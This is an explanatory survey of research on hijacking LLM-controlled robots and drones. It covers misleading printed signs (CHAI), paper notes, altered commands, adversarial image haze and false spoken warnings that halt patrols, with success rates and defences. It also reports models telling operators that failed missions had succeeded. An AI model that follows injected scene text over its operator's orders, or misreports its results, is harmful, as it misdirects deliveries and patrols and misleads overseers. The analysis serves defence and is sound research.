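*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", describes the most widely reported experiment on signs. The attacker can only put readable text where the vehicle's camera will see it, and can't touch the vehicle, break into its computers or alter the camera's picture.

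This outsider still knows the vehicle's task and its model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker never sees the model's weights, but it looks closer to grey-box on Liu and colleagues' scale. A patient thief or an intruder might have this knowledge and preparation, but a passer-by with a marker pen would not.

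The researchers used an automated search to produce the signs and tried them on three tasks. In each one a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, had to make a decision:

- In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs, one empty and one crowded with people. The sign was on the crowded roof.
- In the tracking task, a drone program called CloudTrack looked for a particular police department's patrol car. The attacker had marked a civilian car to match the description.
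- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM looked at six camera views and chose the car's next action. The sign called for an unsafe one.

The study tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model that can run on the vehicle itself. Both date from 2024, and the study included no newer models.

An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table compares success rates on the images used to develop the signs with rates on new images. The "no sign" column shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on the new images when no sign was present.

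| Task and model | No sign | Sign, images used in the search | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

Against GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on new images as on familiar ones, so the attacker doesn't need to predict exactly what the camera will see. With a sign present, InternVL chose the attacker's action on 51.3% of new driving images, but it did so a third of the time with no sign, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points. The whole collection contained only slightly more than a hundred images.

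Published figures for the experiment differ. The landing rate is 72.8% in the current paper but 68.1% in both UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* and the report by The Decoder. The lower number probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. The tracking rate is 95.5% in the paper's introduction and both press accounts, 92.0% and 92.5% in the results section, and "up to 93%" in the conclusion. The figures in the results section are the safest to use because each is listed with its model and spread. Describing all three rates as simulation results is also slightly misleading, since the driving images were real street photographs with signs added.

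The 92% success rate for landing that The Decoder also mentions comes from a separate test, in which a simulated drone flew the whole approach while the view, height and light kept changing. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the other, debris-strewn roof diverted it in 92% of runs.

### The test on a real vehicle

Burbano and colleagues ran the physical test with a small robotic car in a university corridor. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the right answer was to stop, and placed printed signs in two positions under good and poor light. GPT-4o answered that the car should proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign in one position and 92.5% in the other. InternVL did so in 54.3% and 42.1% of cases. Without a sign, the rates were 4.3% for GPT-4o and 17.4% for InternVL. The "at least 87%" in summaries of the study therefore applies only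 to GPT-4o.

The paper does not make entirely clear what these percentages count. It describes a success as the car moving forward and colliding, but it also describes evaluating the attack on photographs taken from the robot's position, and its general measure is the model's answer. The percentages are best read as rates of wrong decisions on real camera images, which is still a harder test than adding a sign to an image digitally.

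In one of its written explanations, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but interpreted the sign's command to go on as information suggesting that it was safe to do so. This false information outweighed the visible obstacle.

Despite its name, most of CHAI is about misleading models rather than commanding them. The landing sign carried a false claim about a roof, and the tracking sign misidentified a car. In both cases the model was still working on the task the operator had set. Chang and colleagues similarly criticize CHAI for mainly asking a model a question about a picture, without making it choose between a user's explicit order and a conflicting sign. When they repeated the landing attack on another model, Qwen, it also chose the unsafe roof, so the weakness doesn't seem limited to CHAI's two models. But their criticism matters for the package robot, whose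 operator has given an explicit order for Room 101.

### Plain signs and newer models

Signs that nobody has tailored to the model often fail. In two examples from Burbano and colleagues, a person held up a sign urging the car on while pedestrians crossed, and GPT-4o correctly stopped. A small change to one of the signs made it work. On the landing task with GPT-4o, switching off one part of the researchers' search cut success from 72.8% to 25.5%, and switching off the other part instead cut it to 6.3%. Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the team doesn't yet understand why small changes to a sign matter so much. This makes the risk hard to estimate, since an operator who sees a few signs fail has learned little about whether the next one will work.

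A larger study of plain notes comes closer to the conflict that Chang and colleagues wanted to see. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with a robot arm, three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. They asked three models to plan a simple sorting job while a printed note in the picture called for a different result. An attack counted as a success only if the plan contained the item and basket that the note called for. The study ran 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note. The attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

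A little over a quarter of the notes worked against the two weaker models, even though nobody had tuned the notes with an automated search. That is a high success rate for an attack that needs only one sheet of paper. The job is a fair stand-in for a diverted delivery, because putting a banana in the wrong basket is no more dangerous than putting it in the right one.

The notes succeeded more often when the operator's orders were more precise. When the operator named only the destination, the notes succeeded in 19.2% of trials with GPT-4o and 21.3% with Gemini. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, the figures rose to 31.8% and 41.2%. One possible reason is that a stated rule gives the note something to amend, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

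Samarakoon and colleagues also found that the models' written reasons referred to the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. The models had almost always noticed the conflict and followed the note. When attacks failed, Gemini's reasons typically mentioned the note and rejected it, while GPT-4o's typically left it out. Someone checking the robot's records would find an explicit rejection more reassuring, because a model that ignores a false notice without mentioning it may also ignore a true one.

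Chang and colleagues' comparison of seven models supports this. Most models could read more than 80% of the text the researchers laid over the pictures, but the text often did not affect their plans. With no added defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful text. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading text and 65.0% of the helpful text, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.5% and 45.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.5% and 9.3%. GPT-5 therefore looks safest against misuse by strangers, but it also looks among the least useful when a sign warns of a real hazard.

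Chang and colleagues don't state which tasks these averages cover, and for image editing alone they report 7.8% and 55.9% on GPT-4o. They describe their robot tasks as the more vulnerable, but they tested only 100 combinations of order and sign in those tasks. They also scored each plan by whether its text had moved closer to the sign's goal than to the user's, a looser test than that of Samarakoon and colleagues, who required the exact item and basket. The results depended heavily on wording, with average success rates on GPT-4o ranging from 4.7% to 28.7% across versions of the misleading text.

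All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025. Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 resisted more often than GPT-4o, which is some sign of progress, but the experiments used different tasks and definitions of success, so the results don't form a trend.

Readable text also works across different models better than patterns designed to confuse a camera, so it is the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses. Chang and colleagues added faint noise to images and tuned it to one open model, which then produced the attacker's plan in up to 94% of cases. The same noise worked at most 14% of the time on a second open model and about 1% on GPT-4o.

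### The argument, premise by premise

Someone might reply that all this is a passing fault that the next generation of models will cure. The case for a lasting problem rests on four premises:

1. The operator's words and the text in the scene reach the same model.
2. The model can't reliably tell who may command it.
3. Some scene text must affect what the robot does.
4. Anyone in a public place can add text to the scene.

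If all four conditions hold, a stranger can sometimes change what the robot does. Using a better camera or forbidding the robot to read text won't fix this.

A designer can avoid the first premise altogether. If the destination arrives as coordinates, as it does in the orders that outside developers send to Serve's robots, and the vision software reports only the positions of obstacles, no sentence from a wall ever reaches a planner. The objection succeeds for machines built that way. It is weaker against a design that puts a second model between the camera and the planner, because the second model may write down the sign's words and pass them on. Chang and colleagues found that one kind of misleading text remained a threat after such a step, since it then reached the planner as ordinary text. The premise holds wherever words from the scene end up in the planner's input, whether as a picture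 or as a description. (False descriptions of what the sensors have found raise a separate problem, which calls for its own filter.)

The second premise is the most disputed. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) attributes indirect prompt injection to language models' inability to separate data from instructions reliably. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely. It also reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, succeeded within ten attempts in more than 30% of test cases. However, developers can train models to give a typed order priority over anything they see, and the low rates for Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 suggest that resistance is possible.

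If that training succeeds, it will protect robots against commands but not against false statements, because the evidence that would expose a false statement isn't in the text. A hospital's own closure notice and a good forgery look the same to any reader, human or machine. A person who doubts the notice can ring the ward, and a robot needs some equivalent way to check. So the premise may become less true of orders as models improve, but it will stay true of notices that claim to report a fact.

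Many robots can work without reading text. Samarakoon and colleagues covered all the text in their images, which stopped every attack without harming the sorting, because a model can recognise a banana without a label. They warn that this may harm tasks that depend on labels. Matching a parcel to a door is one such task. Burbano and colleagues give the example of flaggers, road workers who direct traffic by hand and with signs, whom self-driving cars have struggled to understand. They argue that a robot that can't read such signals loses much of the reason for having a vision-language model.

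That argument is stronger for a vehicle in a city street than for a robot on a fixed hospital map. A robot that has to read signs may need to use them to change its path, identify an object or add to a report. But none of the examples in these studies requires letting a sign change who receives a package or when a patrol ends.

The fourth premise is less obvious than it sounds, because most plain notes fail, and the signs in CHAI required knowledge of the model and its instructions. Inside a building, staff can take down a notice they don't recognise. But CHAI's signs also worked in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English, so a guard or a filter that looks only for English would miss some of them. Text can also cause harm without an attacker. In a street scene that Chang and colleagues edited, an advertisement made the model plan a turn after the user had told it to drive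 ahead.

When a planner reads signs and can also change the mission, the operator can't rely on the model to keep sign text from changing the mission. This does not mean that anyone can hijack any robot that reads. Burbano and colleagues conclude that filtering the text is not enough, and that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its state, surroundings and mission. Liu and colleagues would go further and label each piece of information with its source and what it is allowed to influence, so that text in the scene could inform the robot about its surroundings but could not override the operator's goal.

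### From a wrong answer to a wrong delivery

According to Liu and colleagues, an attack through language has its physical effect only if the model accepts the attacker's goal, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot can carry out that plan. Many attacks that work on text fail at the last step because the place is out of reach, a collision check blocks the movement, the robot lacks the skill, or another action has to come first.

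They propose reporting two rates in place of one. If N is the number of missions tested, then:

- planning success rate = missions in which the plan meets the attacker's goal ÷ N
- execution success rate = missions that end in the state the attacker wanted ÷ N

Dividing the execution rate by the planning rate shows roughly what share of the attacker's plans the robot completes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sign persuades the model in 80 of 100 missions, the planner produces a plan that serves the attacker in 60 of those, and the robot completes 30 of the plans. The planning rate is 60% and the execution rate 30%, so the robot did not complete half of the bad plans. A study that counted only the model's answers would have reported an attack success rate of 80%.

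Most of the figures in this section measure the earlier stages, when a model chooses or plans an action. CHAI's three main tasks count a model's choice of roof, car or driving action. Samarakoon and colleagues count plans, which no robot arm carried out. Chang and colleagues also count plans, apart from a few demonstrations. Only CHAI's simulated flights followed the drone all the way to a roof, and its controller was simulated too.

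How much to discount these rates depends on the attacker's goal. In the test with the robotic car, a separate brake that stopped for obstacles would have prevented the collision whatever the model had answered. The controller would not block a diversion from Room 101 to Room 103, because it treats both rooms alike. Once the planner has accepted the wrong room, the robot will probably reach it about as often as it reaches the right one. A drone that accepts an order to land will probably carry it out just as reliably, because every autopilot can land.

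A single rate may also understate the risk, because a drone sees a sign in many frames as it approaches, and one wrong decision may be enough. This could help explain why the simulated flights went wrong in 92% of runs, compared with 72.8% for the still images, though the two tests used different scenes and aren't strictly comparable. A delivery robot may pass the same notice every day. If each pass carried an independent 5% chance of a diversion, the chance of at least one diversion in twenty passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real passes are not independent, since a model tends to give the same answer to the same picture, so the true figure could be far lower for one notice and far higher for another.

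Finally, if an attack counts as successful only when the robot does exactly what the attacker wanted, other failures go uncounted. The artwork made the robot arm refuse to put the toy in the box, a result nobody had asked for. A study of diversions would not have counted this as a success, even though the user's task failed.

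## Diverting a delivery without causing a hazard

A collision check won't stop an attacker from diverting a package from Room 101 to Room 103, because both trips are equally safe. In a September 2026 paper, Chepuri and Srivastava call this attack safety-compliant mission hijacking and define it precisely enough to distinguish it from other causes of misdelivery.

### What counts as a diversion

The definition applies to a plan, meaning the list of actions that the planner proposes. It multiplies three factors, each of which is either 1 or 0:

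SCMH = X × SA × (1 − AA)

The plan is a hijacking if the result is 1.

- X is 1 if the robot can carry out the whole plan from its current state. A plan that leads through a locked door has an X of 0.
- SA (safety acceptance) is 1 if the safety check accepts every action. It is itself a product with one value per action, so a single rejected action makes it 0.
- AA (authorisation acceptance) is 1 if the mission permits every action. It is also a product, so a single unauthorised action makes it 0, which turns the last factor, 1 − AA, into 1.

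The actions a mission permits depend on the robot's state and the time. The robot may be allowed to put the package down in Room 101 but not in the corridor outside. If the mission expires at 14:30, an action authorised at 14:29 is no longer authorised at 14:31.

The table applies the formula to five ways the trip could go.

| What happens | X | SA | AA | SCMH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice leads the planner to choose Room 103 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
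| The planner chooses Room 103 by a route where the robot could fall down a staircase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The planner chooses Room 103, which is behind a locked door | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| The planner chooses Room 101, but the robot misjudges its position and stops at Room 103 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The operator changes the order to Room 103 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The staircase plan is still a diversion in the ordinary sense, but the formula excludes it because a safety check would catch it. Chepuri and Srivastava want to isolate the plans that pass such a check.

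A navigation error looks the same as a diversion to the person waiting in Room 101, but the fault is in the robot's estimate of its own position rather than in its plan. Comparing the plan with the order therefore won't reveal the error. If the positioning software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, even a correct check will allow the robot to put the package down.

A legitimate change of address may be worded exactly like an attack and differ only in who made it. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose testing defences with pairs of identical changes, only one of which an authorised person has approved. A robot that refused both would be safe from diversion, but the hospital could not redirect a delivery when a ward really had closed.

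The formula has no term for an attacker, so a planner that picked Room 103 through its own mistake would also get a 1. The result shows that the robot was about to exceed its orders, but not why.

Whether a delivery counts as diverted also depends on how precisely the operator wrote the order. If the operator authorised delivery to any nurse station on the floor, going to the one in Room 103 is not a diversion. If the operator typed the wrong room by mistake, going there is still authorised.

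The formula detects forbidden actions but not failures to take required ones. If the mission allows the robot to wait, it can wait in the corridor all afternoon without doing anything unauthorised. False stop warnings can therefore ruin a delivery without making the formula equal 1, even though Chepuri and Srivastava list them as a form of mission hijacking.

### Scoring the trip to Room 103

The formula gives only a yes or a no. To compare plans, Chepuri and Srivastava also define a mission-deviation score, which runs from 0 to 1. They split each action into fields, such as the object and the destination, and give each field a weight for its importance. The score for one action is:

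D(action) = total weight of the fields that violate the mission ÷ total weight of all fields

The table scores the step "go to Room 103" using weights invented for this example. Provenance is the record of the channel through which information entered the system.

| Field | Invented weight | What the mission permits | What the step contains | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 1 | Drive, pick up, put down | Drive | No |
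| Object | 2 | The package | The package | No |
| Starting place | 1 | The desk | The desk | No |
| Destination | 3 | Room 101 | Room 103 | Yes |
| Numerical settings | 1 | Walking speed | Walking speed | No |
| Provenance of the destination | 2 | The operator | Text seen by the camera | Yes |

The two violated fields have a combined weight of 5, out of 10 for all six fields, so the step scores 0.5.

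The plan has four steps. Going to the desk and picking up the package each score 0. Going to Room 103 and putting the package down there each score 0.5. The plan's score is its highest step score, which is 0.5.

Chepuri and Srivastava use the maximum because one unauthorised action is enough to violate a mission, and an average would hide it. The average here is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.25. If the planner described the same trip in 20 steps, 18 of them harmless, the average would fall to 0.05 even though the package still went to the wrong room, while the maximum would stay at 0.5.

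The maximum also has a weakness, since a plan with one bad step can score as high as a plan with ten bad steps. Chepuri and Srivastava allow experiments to report the average as well.

The weights affect only the ranking. A robot that drives slightly faster than its mission allows would score 0.1 with these weights, but its plan would still be unauthorised. The score also does not measure harm. A trip to the room next door and a trip to a thief's van would both score 0.5, because in each case the destination is wrong and came from the wrong source.

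### Kinds of diversion

An attacker can change more than the delivery address. Chepuri and Srivastava describe the kinds of change below with examples from ground robots and robot arms. The patrol column extends these kinds to the guard's drone.

| What changes | Package for Room 101 | Two-hour patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The package goes to Room 103 | The drone films a neighbouring site |
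| Object | A similar package goes to Room 101 | The drone follows the wrong vehicle |
| Area | The robot takes a route through a private office | The drone flies beyond the fence |
| Tools | The robot records video on a job that needs only navigation | The drone sends its video to an outside service |
| Settings | The robot drives faster than the order allows, though within its general speed limit | The drone records at a higher resolution or for longer than the guard approved |

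Some of these cases are harder to classify for a drone. Flying beyond the fence may also break an airspace rule that the safety check enforces, whereas a corridor robot that enters an office breaks no such rule. If the drone's plan does break one, the check should reject it and the formula would give 0.

People soon complain about a missing package, but they may not complain if a robot makes extra recordings and still delivers the right package to the right room on time. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured how often a robot finishes its own job and also does what an attacker wants. They told a simulated kitchen robot, controlled by the small model GPT-4o-mini, to put food in a fridge, and added false text that called for harmful extra actions or a change to the job itself. The robot did both in 10 of 80 runs (12.5%). A monitor that checked only whether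 the food had reached the fridge would have recorded all ten as successes.

An attacker can also reuse real orders without changing them. Resending yesterday's completed order, or giving one robot's order to another with stronger tools, could cause an unauthorised trip.

### How often planners accepted the change

Chepuri and Srivastava tested two planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a local computer. In each trial, the planner received an authorised mission and a false observation that contradicted it. The observation was presented as text from the camera, a speech transcript or a printed note.

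Each planner was tested under two conditions. In the first, the false observations came from fixed templates, worded more insistently over up to three rounds. In the second, another copy of the planner's model read the planner's last answer and revised the false observation. Each condition had 60 trials, ten for each of six kinds of change. A trial counted as a successful attack if the planner proposed an action that altered a protected part of the mission.

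| Change | Haiku, fixed | Haiku, adaptive | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Object | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Area | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Tools or recording | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Settings | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Observation treated as an official update | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
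| All trials | 18.3% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| 95% interval, all trials | 11–30% | 12–32% | 72–91% | 47–71% |
| 95% interval, destination only | 0–28% | 2–40% | 72–100% | 31–83% |

Haiku never accepted a changed destination from a fixed template in ten trials, but that result is reasonably compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, the upper end of the interval. At that rate, a robot that makes hundreds of deliveries could be diverted many times.

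The overall percentages also count every kind of change equally, which makes them less informative than they look. Ten of Haiku's eleven failures with fixed templates involved the object. Without that category, its rate falls from 18.3% to 2% (1 of 50), and its adaptive rate falls from 20.0% to 10% (5 of 50). An operator worried about addresses would therefore find Haiku fairly resistant, but a pharmacy worried about delivering the wrong box of medicine would not.

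The experiment doesn't establish why objects were Haiku's weak point. One possible reason is that the template for objects included a factual claim the model couldn't check, that a label or colour in the original order was out of date. A new destination, by contrast, openly conflicts with the order.

Letting a model revise the attack didn't always help. It produced a few successes against Haiku in new categories, but lowered the success rate against Qwen from 83.3% to 60.0%. The attacker in the Qwen test was another copy of Qwen, so the drop may be due more to the limits of a small model as an attacker than to any strength of the planner.

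The gap between the planners is the most useful result for an operator. A company that replaced one with the other could go from almost no accepted changes of address to accepting most of them, with no change to its robots, maps or orders. (The authorisation gate that Chepuri and Srivastava placed after the planner rejected the unauthorised actions from both models.)

These results come from two small models that are no longer current. Larger models may resist better, as GPT-5 did when Chang and colleagues showed it misleading signs. The fixed-template trials varied only the random seed within each kind of change, so the intervals reflect chance in the models' answers and don't cover other buildings, missions or wordings.

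The trials counted planner outputs and used no simulator or physical robot, so they don't show that each plan met the full definition. Chepuri and Srivastava did apply the full definition to eleven unauthorised actions they wrote by hand, and a safety check alone accepted all of them. This illustrates that a safety check can miss unauthorised actions, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because they designed the actions to be safe.

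### From an accepted change to a changed delivery

The kitchen experiment comes closer to a delivery, because a simulated robot had to act on the false text. In one set of ten runs, Nagaraja and colleagues used a false notice to try to redirect the food from the fridge to another container. The robot never put anything in the fridge, and it carried out the redirection only once. Without an attack, it had completed the job in seven of ten runs.

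So a notice meant to divert the robot usually stopped it from working instead. A corridor robot might follow the false order more successfully, since Room 103 is already on its map and going there takes no new skill, whereas the kitchen robot had to find and use a different container.

Longer attacks were less successful when the attacker's text reached the robot as an observation. Across three styles of wording, the robot completed an average of 63% of the steps in a two-step attack but only 15% in a four-step one. This makes elaborate attacks somewhat less worrying, but an attacker can change a delivery's address without adding any steps.

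The percentages would probably be lower for a real notice, because Nagaraja and colleagues put the text straight into the robot's list of observations. A robot reading a notice through its camera would sometimes misread it.

They also tested two robots that shared one planner, which received both robots' observations in a single prompt. When only the first-listed robot's observations contained the false text, the second robot carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When only the second robot's observations contained it, the first robot was never affected. In a delivery fleet built this way, a notice that one robot passes could send a different robot to the wrong room, and the diverted robot's camera footage would not show the notice.

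### Diversion without a false order

An attacker can also send a robot to the wrong place while its order still appears correct.

In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images in a standard navigation test, where a program receives a written description of a route and moves through a simulated building by choosing among nearby viewpoints. They added a smooth, haze-like pattern of light and colour, with no words in it, to every image and adjusted the pattern according to how the program behaved.

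An attack counted as successful if the program failed on a route it had completed with clean images. Attacks succeeded in 49.70% of cases against HAMT, a navigation model that doesn't use a large language model. They succeeded against MapGPT, which does use one, in 65.96% of cases with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V. The HAMT test used 2,349 instructions, and the MapGPT tests used a sample of 165.

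A run counted as a failure if the program stopped too far from its goal. The attacker didn't choose where it stopped, so these figures are better evidence about lost parcels than about parcels delivered to a thief. HAMT stopped an average of 6.05 metres from the goal under attack and 3.94 metres without an attack. The extra two metres could be enough to reach the next door in a corridor.

The haze was only somewhat more effective against MapGPT than ordinary visual noise, which the researchers also tuned. The noise made MapGPT fail in 58.76% of cases on Qwen3-VL and 76.92% on GPT-4V. Some of MapGPT's weakness may therefore be a general sensitivity to poor images, and a dirty lens could cause failures without an attacker. The noise made HAMT fail in only 19.10% of cases, so the particular pattern of the haze mattered more there.

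This attack requires much more access than taping up a notice. The attacker has to change the images after the camera captures them. Li and colleagues also used the program's action probabilities and its distance from the goal to improve the pattern. A passer-by wouldn't have such access, though an insider or a supplier might.

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) altered the user's command instead. Their attacker could change a few characters before the robot started, but the result still had to read as the original command and couldn't mention the attacker's goal. The robot received the same altered command each time it chose its next movements. An attack counted as a success only if the object ended up where the attacker wanted and the original task failed.

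The researchers tested nine vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. Attack success rates ranged from 82.8% to 97.5%, and a typical attack changed two to five characters in the command. These rates cover only cases in which the robot could complete both the original task and the attacker's task when given a plain command for each. In tests with three of the model families, altered commands also redirected a real tabletop arm.

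The researchers traced the effect inside one of the models and found it concentrated in the word that named the destination. The model had in effect misread the destination, though the sentence still looked right to a person. An operator investigating a wrong delivery might find only an order for the right room with a spelling mistake, and a vision-language-action model may leave no written plan to compare it with.

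The attacker needs to control the command text and try many versions of it on the model, so the most likely attackers are insiders and people who can tamper with the ordering software. A customer whose order notes reach the model unedited might control the text but probably couldn't try many versions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested only manipulation tasks and warn that navigation may differ.

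Replacing each command with the closest match from an approved list cut the attack's success rate against one model from 95.1% to 7.4%, but the robot also succeeded about 6% less often in normal use. A delivery company can avoid the problem more simply by having staff choose the destination, such as Room 101, from a menu.

Comparing the robot's stated destination with the one in its order wouldn't catch either attack, because both destinations would still appear to be Room 101. The operator would have to check where the robot actually went.

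### What a diverted delivery costs

If anyone can open the hold, whoever is in Room 103 can take the package, and the operator loses it as well as the trip. If the hold opens only with a code sent to the right recipient, the package should stay inside until staff send the robot back.

Locking the cargo compartment helps a shop more than a hospital. If a robot is diverted, the operator can refund a late meal, but a patient whose medicine was due at 14:30 still misses the dose, even if the lock keeps the medicine safe. The lock also has to hold wherever the robot ends up, because a thief who can choose the destination can pick a quiet place where there is time to force the lid.

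A lock adds protection only if the planner can't open it. If the planner can call an unlock function, the false notice that changes the destination room might also make it open the hold. The server flaws that Cynerio found in hospital robots would have let an attacker both redirect a robot and open its hold.

Checking the recipient can fail if the system verifies only that the person is a valid customer, not that they ordered this package. A dishonest customer could then redirect someone else's order and open the hold with their own code. Pudu's servers had the same kind of flaw, since they accepted any valid login for any robot.

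Locks and recipient checks don't stop a robot from delivering the wrong object. The nurse in Room 101 can enter the right code and still receive another patient's medicine, and the successful check may make the nurse less likely to read the label. This matters for a planner like Haiku, which mostly refused changes of address but often accepted changes of object. A hospital using it would need to scan the package itself at loading and at handover.

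Extra recording is also unaffected by a lock, because what the attacker takes is the video.

Unlike a delivery robot, a patrol drone has no cargo compartment to lock. If it films the wrong gate for twenty minutes, a guard can send it back to the right one, but the footage it missed there can't be recovered.

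## Ending a drone patrol early

An intruder only needs the patrol drone to stop watching the fence. Ending the patrol early achieves this, but a drone that stays in the air without doing useful work also leaves the fence unwatched, so the table includes both.

| Form | What the drone does | What the guard sees |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Flies home and lands on its pad | The normal end of a patrol |
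| Landing | Comes down where it is, or at the nearest clear spot | A landed aircraft, possibly outside the fence |
| Hovering | Holds its position until the battery runs low | A live picture of one place |
| Motor cut | Falls | A lost link or a wreck |
| Repeated alerts | Calls the guard to hazards or people that aren't there | A busy night |
| Endless replanning | Works out a new route after every warning and never finishes one | A stream of plausible status messages |

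Comparing the drone's plan with its order catches many diversions but helps much less when an attacker tries to end a patrol early, because almost every mission permits the drone to hover, return and land. Liu and colleagues treat availability, meaning whether the robot does its work at all, as a security property separate from integrity, privacy and physical safety.

### What a gap is worth

As a made-up example, suppose a drone passes each gate every ten minutes. The drone will film an intruder who needs fifteen minutes at a gate. But if the intruder makes the drone land an hour early, they have that hour to work without being filmed, and they know when it starts.

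An attacker gains less from ending a patrol early if the patrol already has gaps. For example, an intruder could wait for Ring's indoor drone to land and recharge. Ending a patrol early matters more at a site with continuous drone coverage and no fixed cameras.

Repeated alerts can also help an intruder by drawing the guard to the north fence while the intruder climbs the south one. Guards who respond to enough false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

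The gap lasts until somebody notices it, and a language model may not report it. In 62 of the 123 trials that Ramos Silva and Burke scored as failures, the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 30 of those 62, it was repeating a success message from the researchers' own server. In 16 trials, the same server fault left legs of the mission unflown after the server had accepted the mission and reported that it had started. In ten of these, the model passed on a report that the mission was complete. No attacker was involved, but a guard who read only the closing message would have believed that the patrol had been completed.

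### Why stopping is easy to cause

Self-driving cars had this problem before language models controlled any robots. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched the planning software of two open-source driving systems for cases in which harmless objects made a car abandon its journey. They found nine faults, seven of which could make a car stop permanently. In their demonstrations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road triggered these faults. One planner added a safety margin around each object and, as a result, treated an empty lane as blocked.

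They called this semantic denial of service. A conventional denial-of-service attack overwhelms a computer with traffic, whereas here the computer works normally but outputs a decision to do nothing.

Wan and colleagues think designers favour caution because a company can lose its reputation and its business after one fatal crash, while an unnecessary stop is mostly an annoyance. That caution is sensible when warnings are genuine, but it also helps attackers who want to stop a robot, because designers have already made stopping easy. Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server, for instance, deliberately lets a model land the aircraft or send it home without confirmation.

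Human help may not end the stoppage quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It called remote operators twice, which made the situation worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The stationary car also forced other drivers into the oncoming lane, so stopping was not clearly the safe choice. (The account comes from a video, and the researchers only suspect that the planning software was at fault.)

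### What stopping costs an aircraft

Unlike a stopped car, which can stay where it is for hours, a hovering drone has to keep its motors running, and this drains the charge it needs to get home. For a drone with eight minutes of flight, a one-minute hover uses about an eighth of the battery.

A drone that lands away from its pad needs a spot clear of people, vehicles and water. An attacker may be able to influence which spot it chooses, as Burbano and colleagues did with signs on a crowded roof. Someone who could both trigger a landing and put up a sign might therefore pick where the drone came down, though the researchers didn't test that combination.

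Cutting the motors is worse still, because a drone that falls over a street could injure someone. Ramos Silva and Burke had a safety pilot cut the motors by radio on two real quadcopters hovering in a netted cage. Both dropped, and one rolled in the air before it came to rest undamaged.

### The household experiment

The fullest evidence on false warnings comes from a simulated household robot. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal tested what happens when a stranger's words reach a planner and look like a safety alert. They used the models Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

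In each trial, the model received a generated picture of a home, a household task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. The researchers inserted a false warning into the transcript, and the model chose its next action from a menu. The fifteen warnings were short phrases in ordinary language. Eight were commands to stop (five in English and three in Chinese), and seven described a hazard. The researchers did not play the warnings aloud and no robot moved, so the results describe only the model's decisions.

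Commands to stop generally caused more hard stops than descriptions of hazards did. The most effective description, of a fault that a camera couldn't see, caused a hard stop in 10.9% of trials. Descriptions that the picture could contradict caused one in as few as 1.7%.

The researchers also varied how speech reached the model:

- The operator and everyone else shared one audio transcript. Depending on the model, the false warnings caused hard stops in 6.7% to 12.2% of trials.
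- The transcript marked the operator as verified and the stranger as unknown. The range was 4.9% to 14.0%. Labels cut InternVL's rate by more than half, but Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often with them than without.
- The operator typed orders separately. The range was 2.2% to 3.9%.

These figures combine all fifteen phrases and all the standing instructions tested. The last arrangement looks like an easy improvement, but the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the methods section, the stranger's words stay in the audio transcript while the operator types, which would mean that a separate channel for the operator reduces stops by half to three quarters. According to the discussion, the low figures are for the same warning placed in the operator's text message, which would mean only that models are more likely to act on a safety warning when it is labelled as sound.

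### Seven instructions for handling warnings

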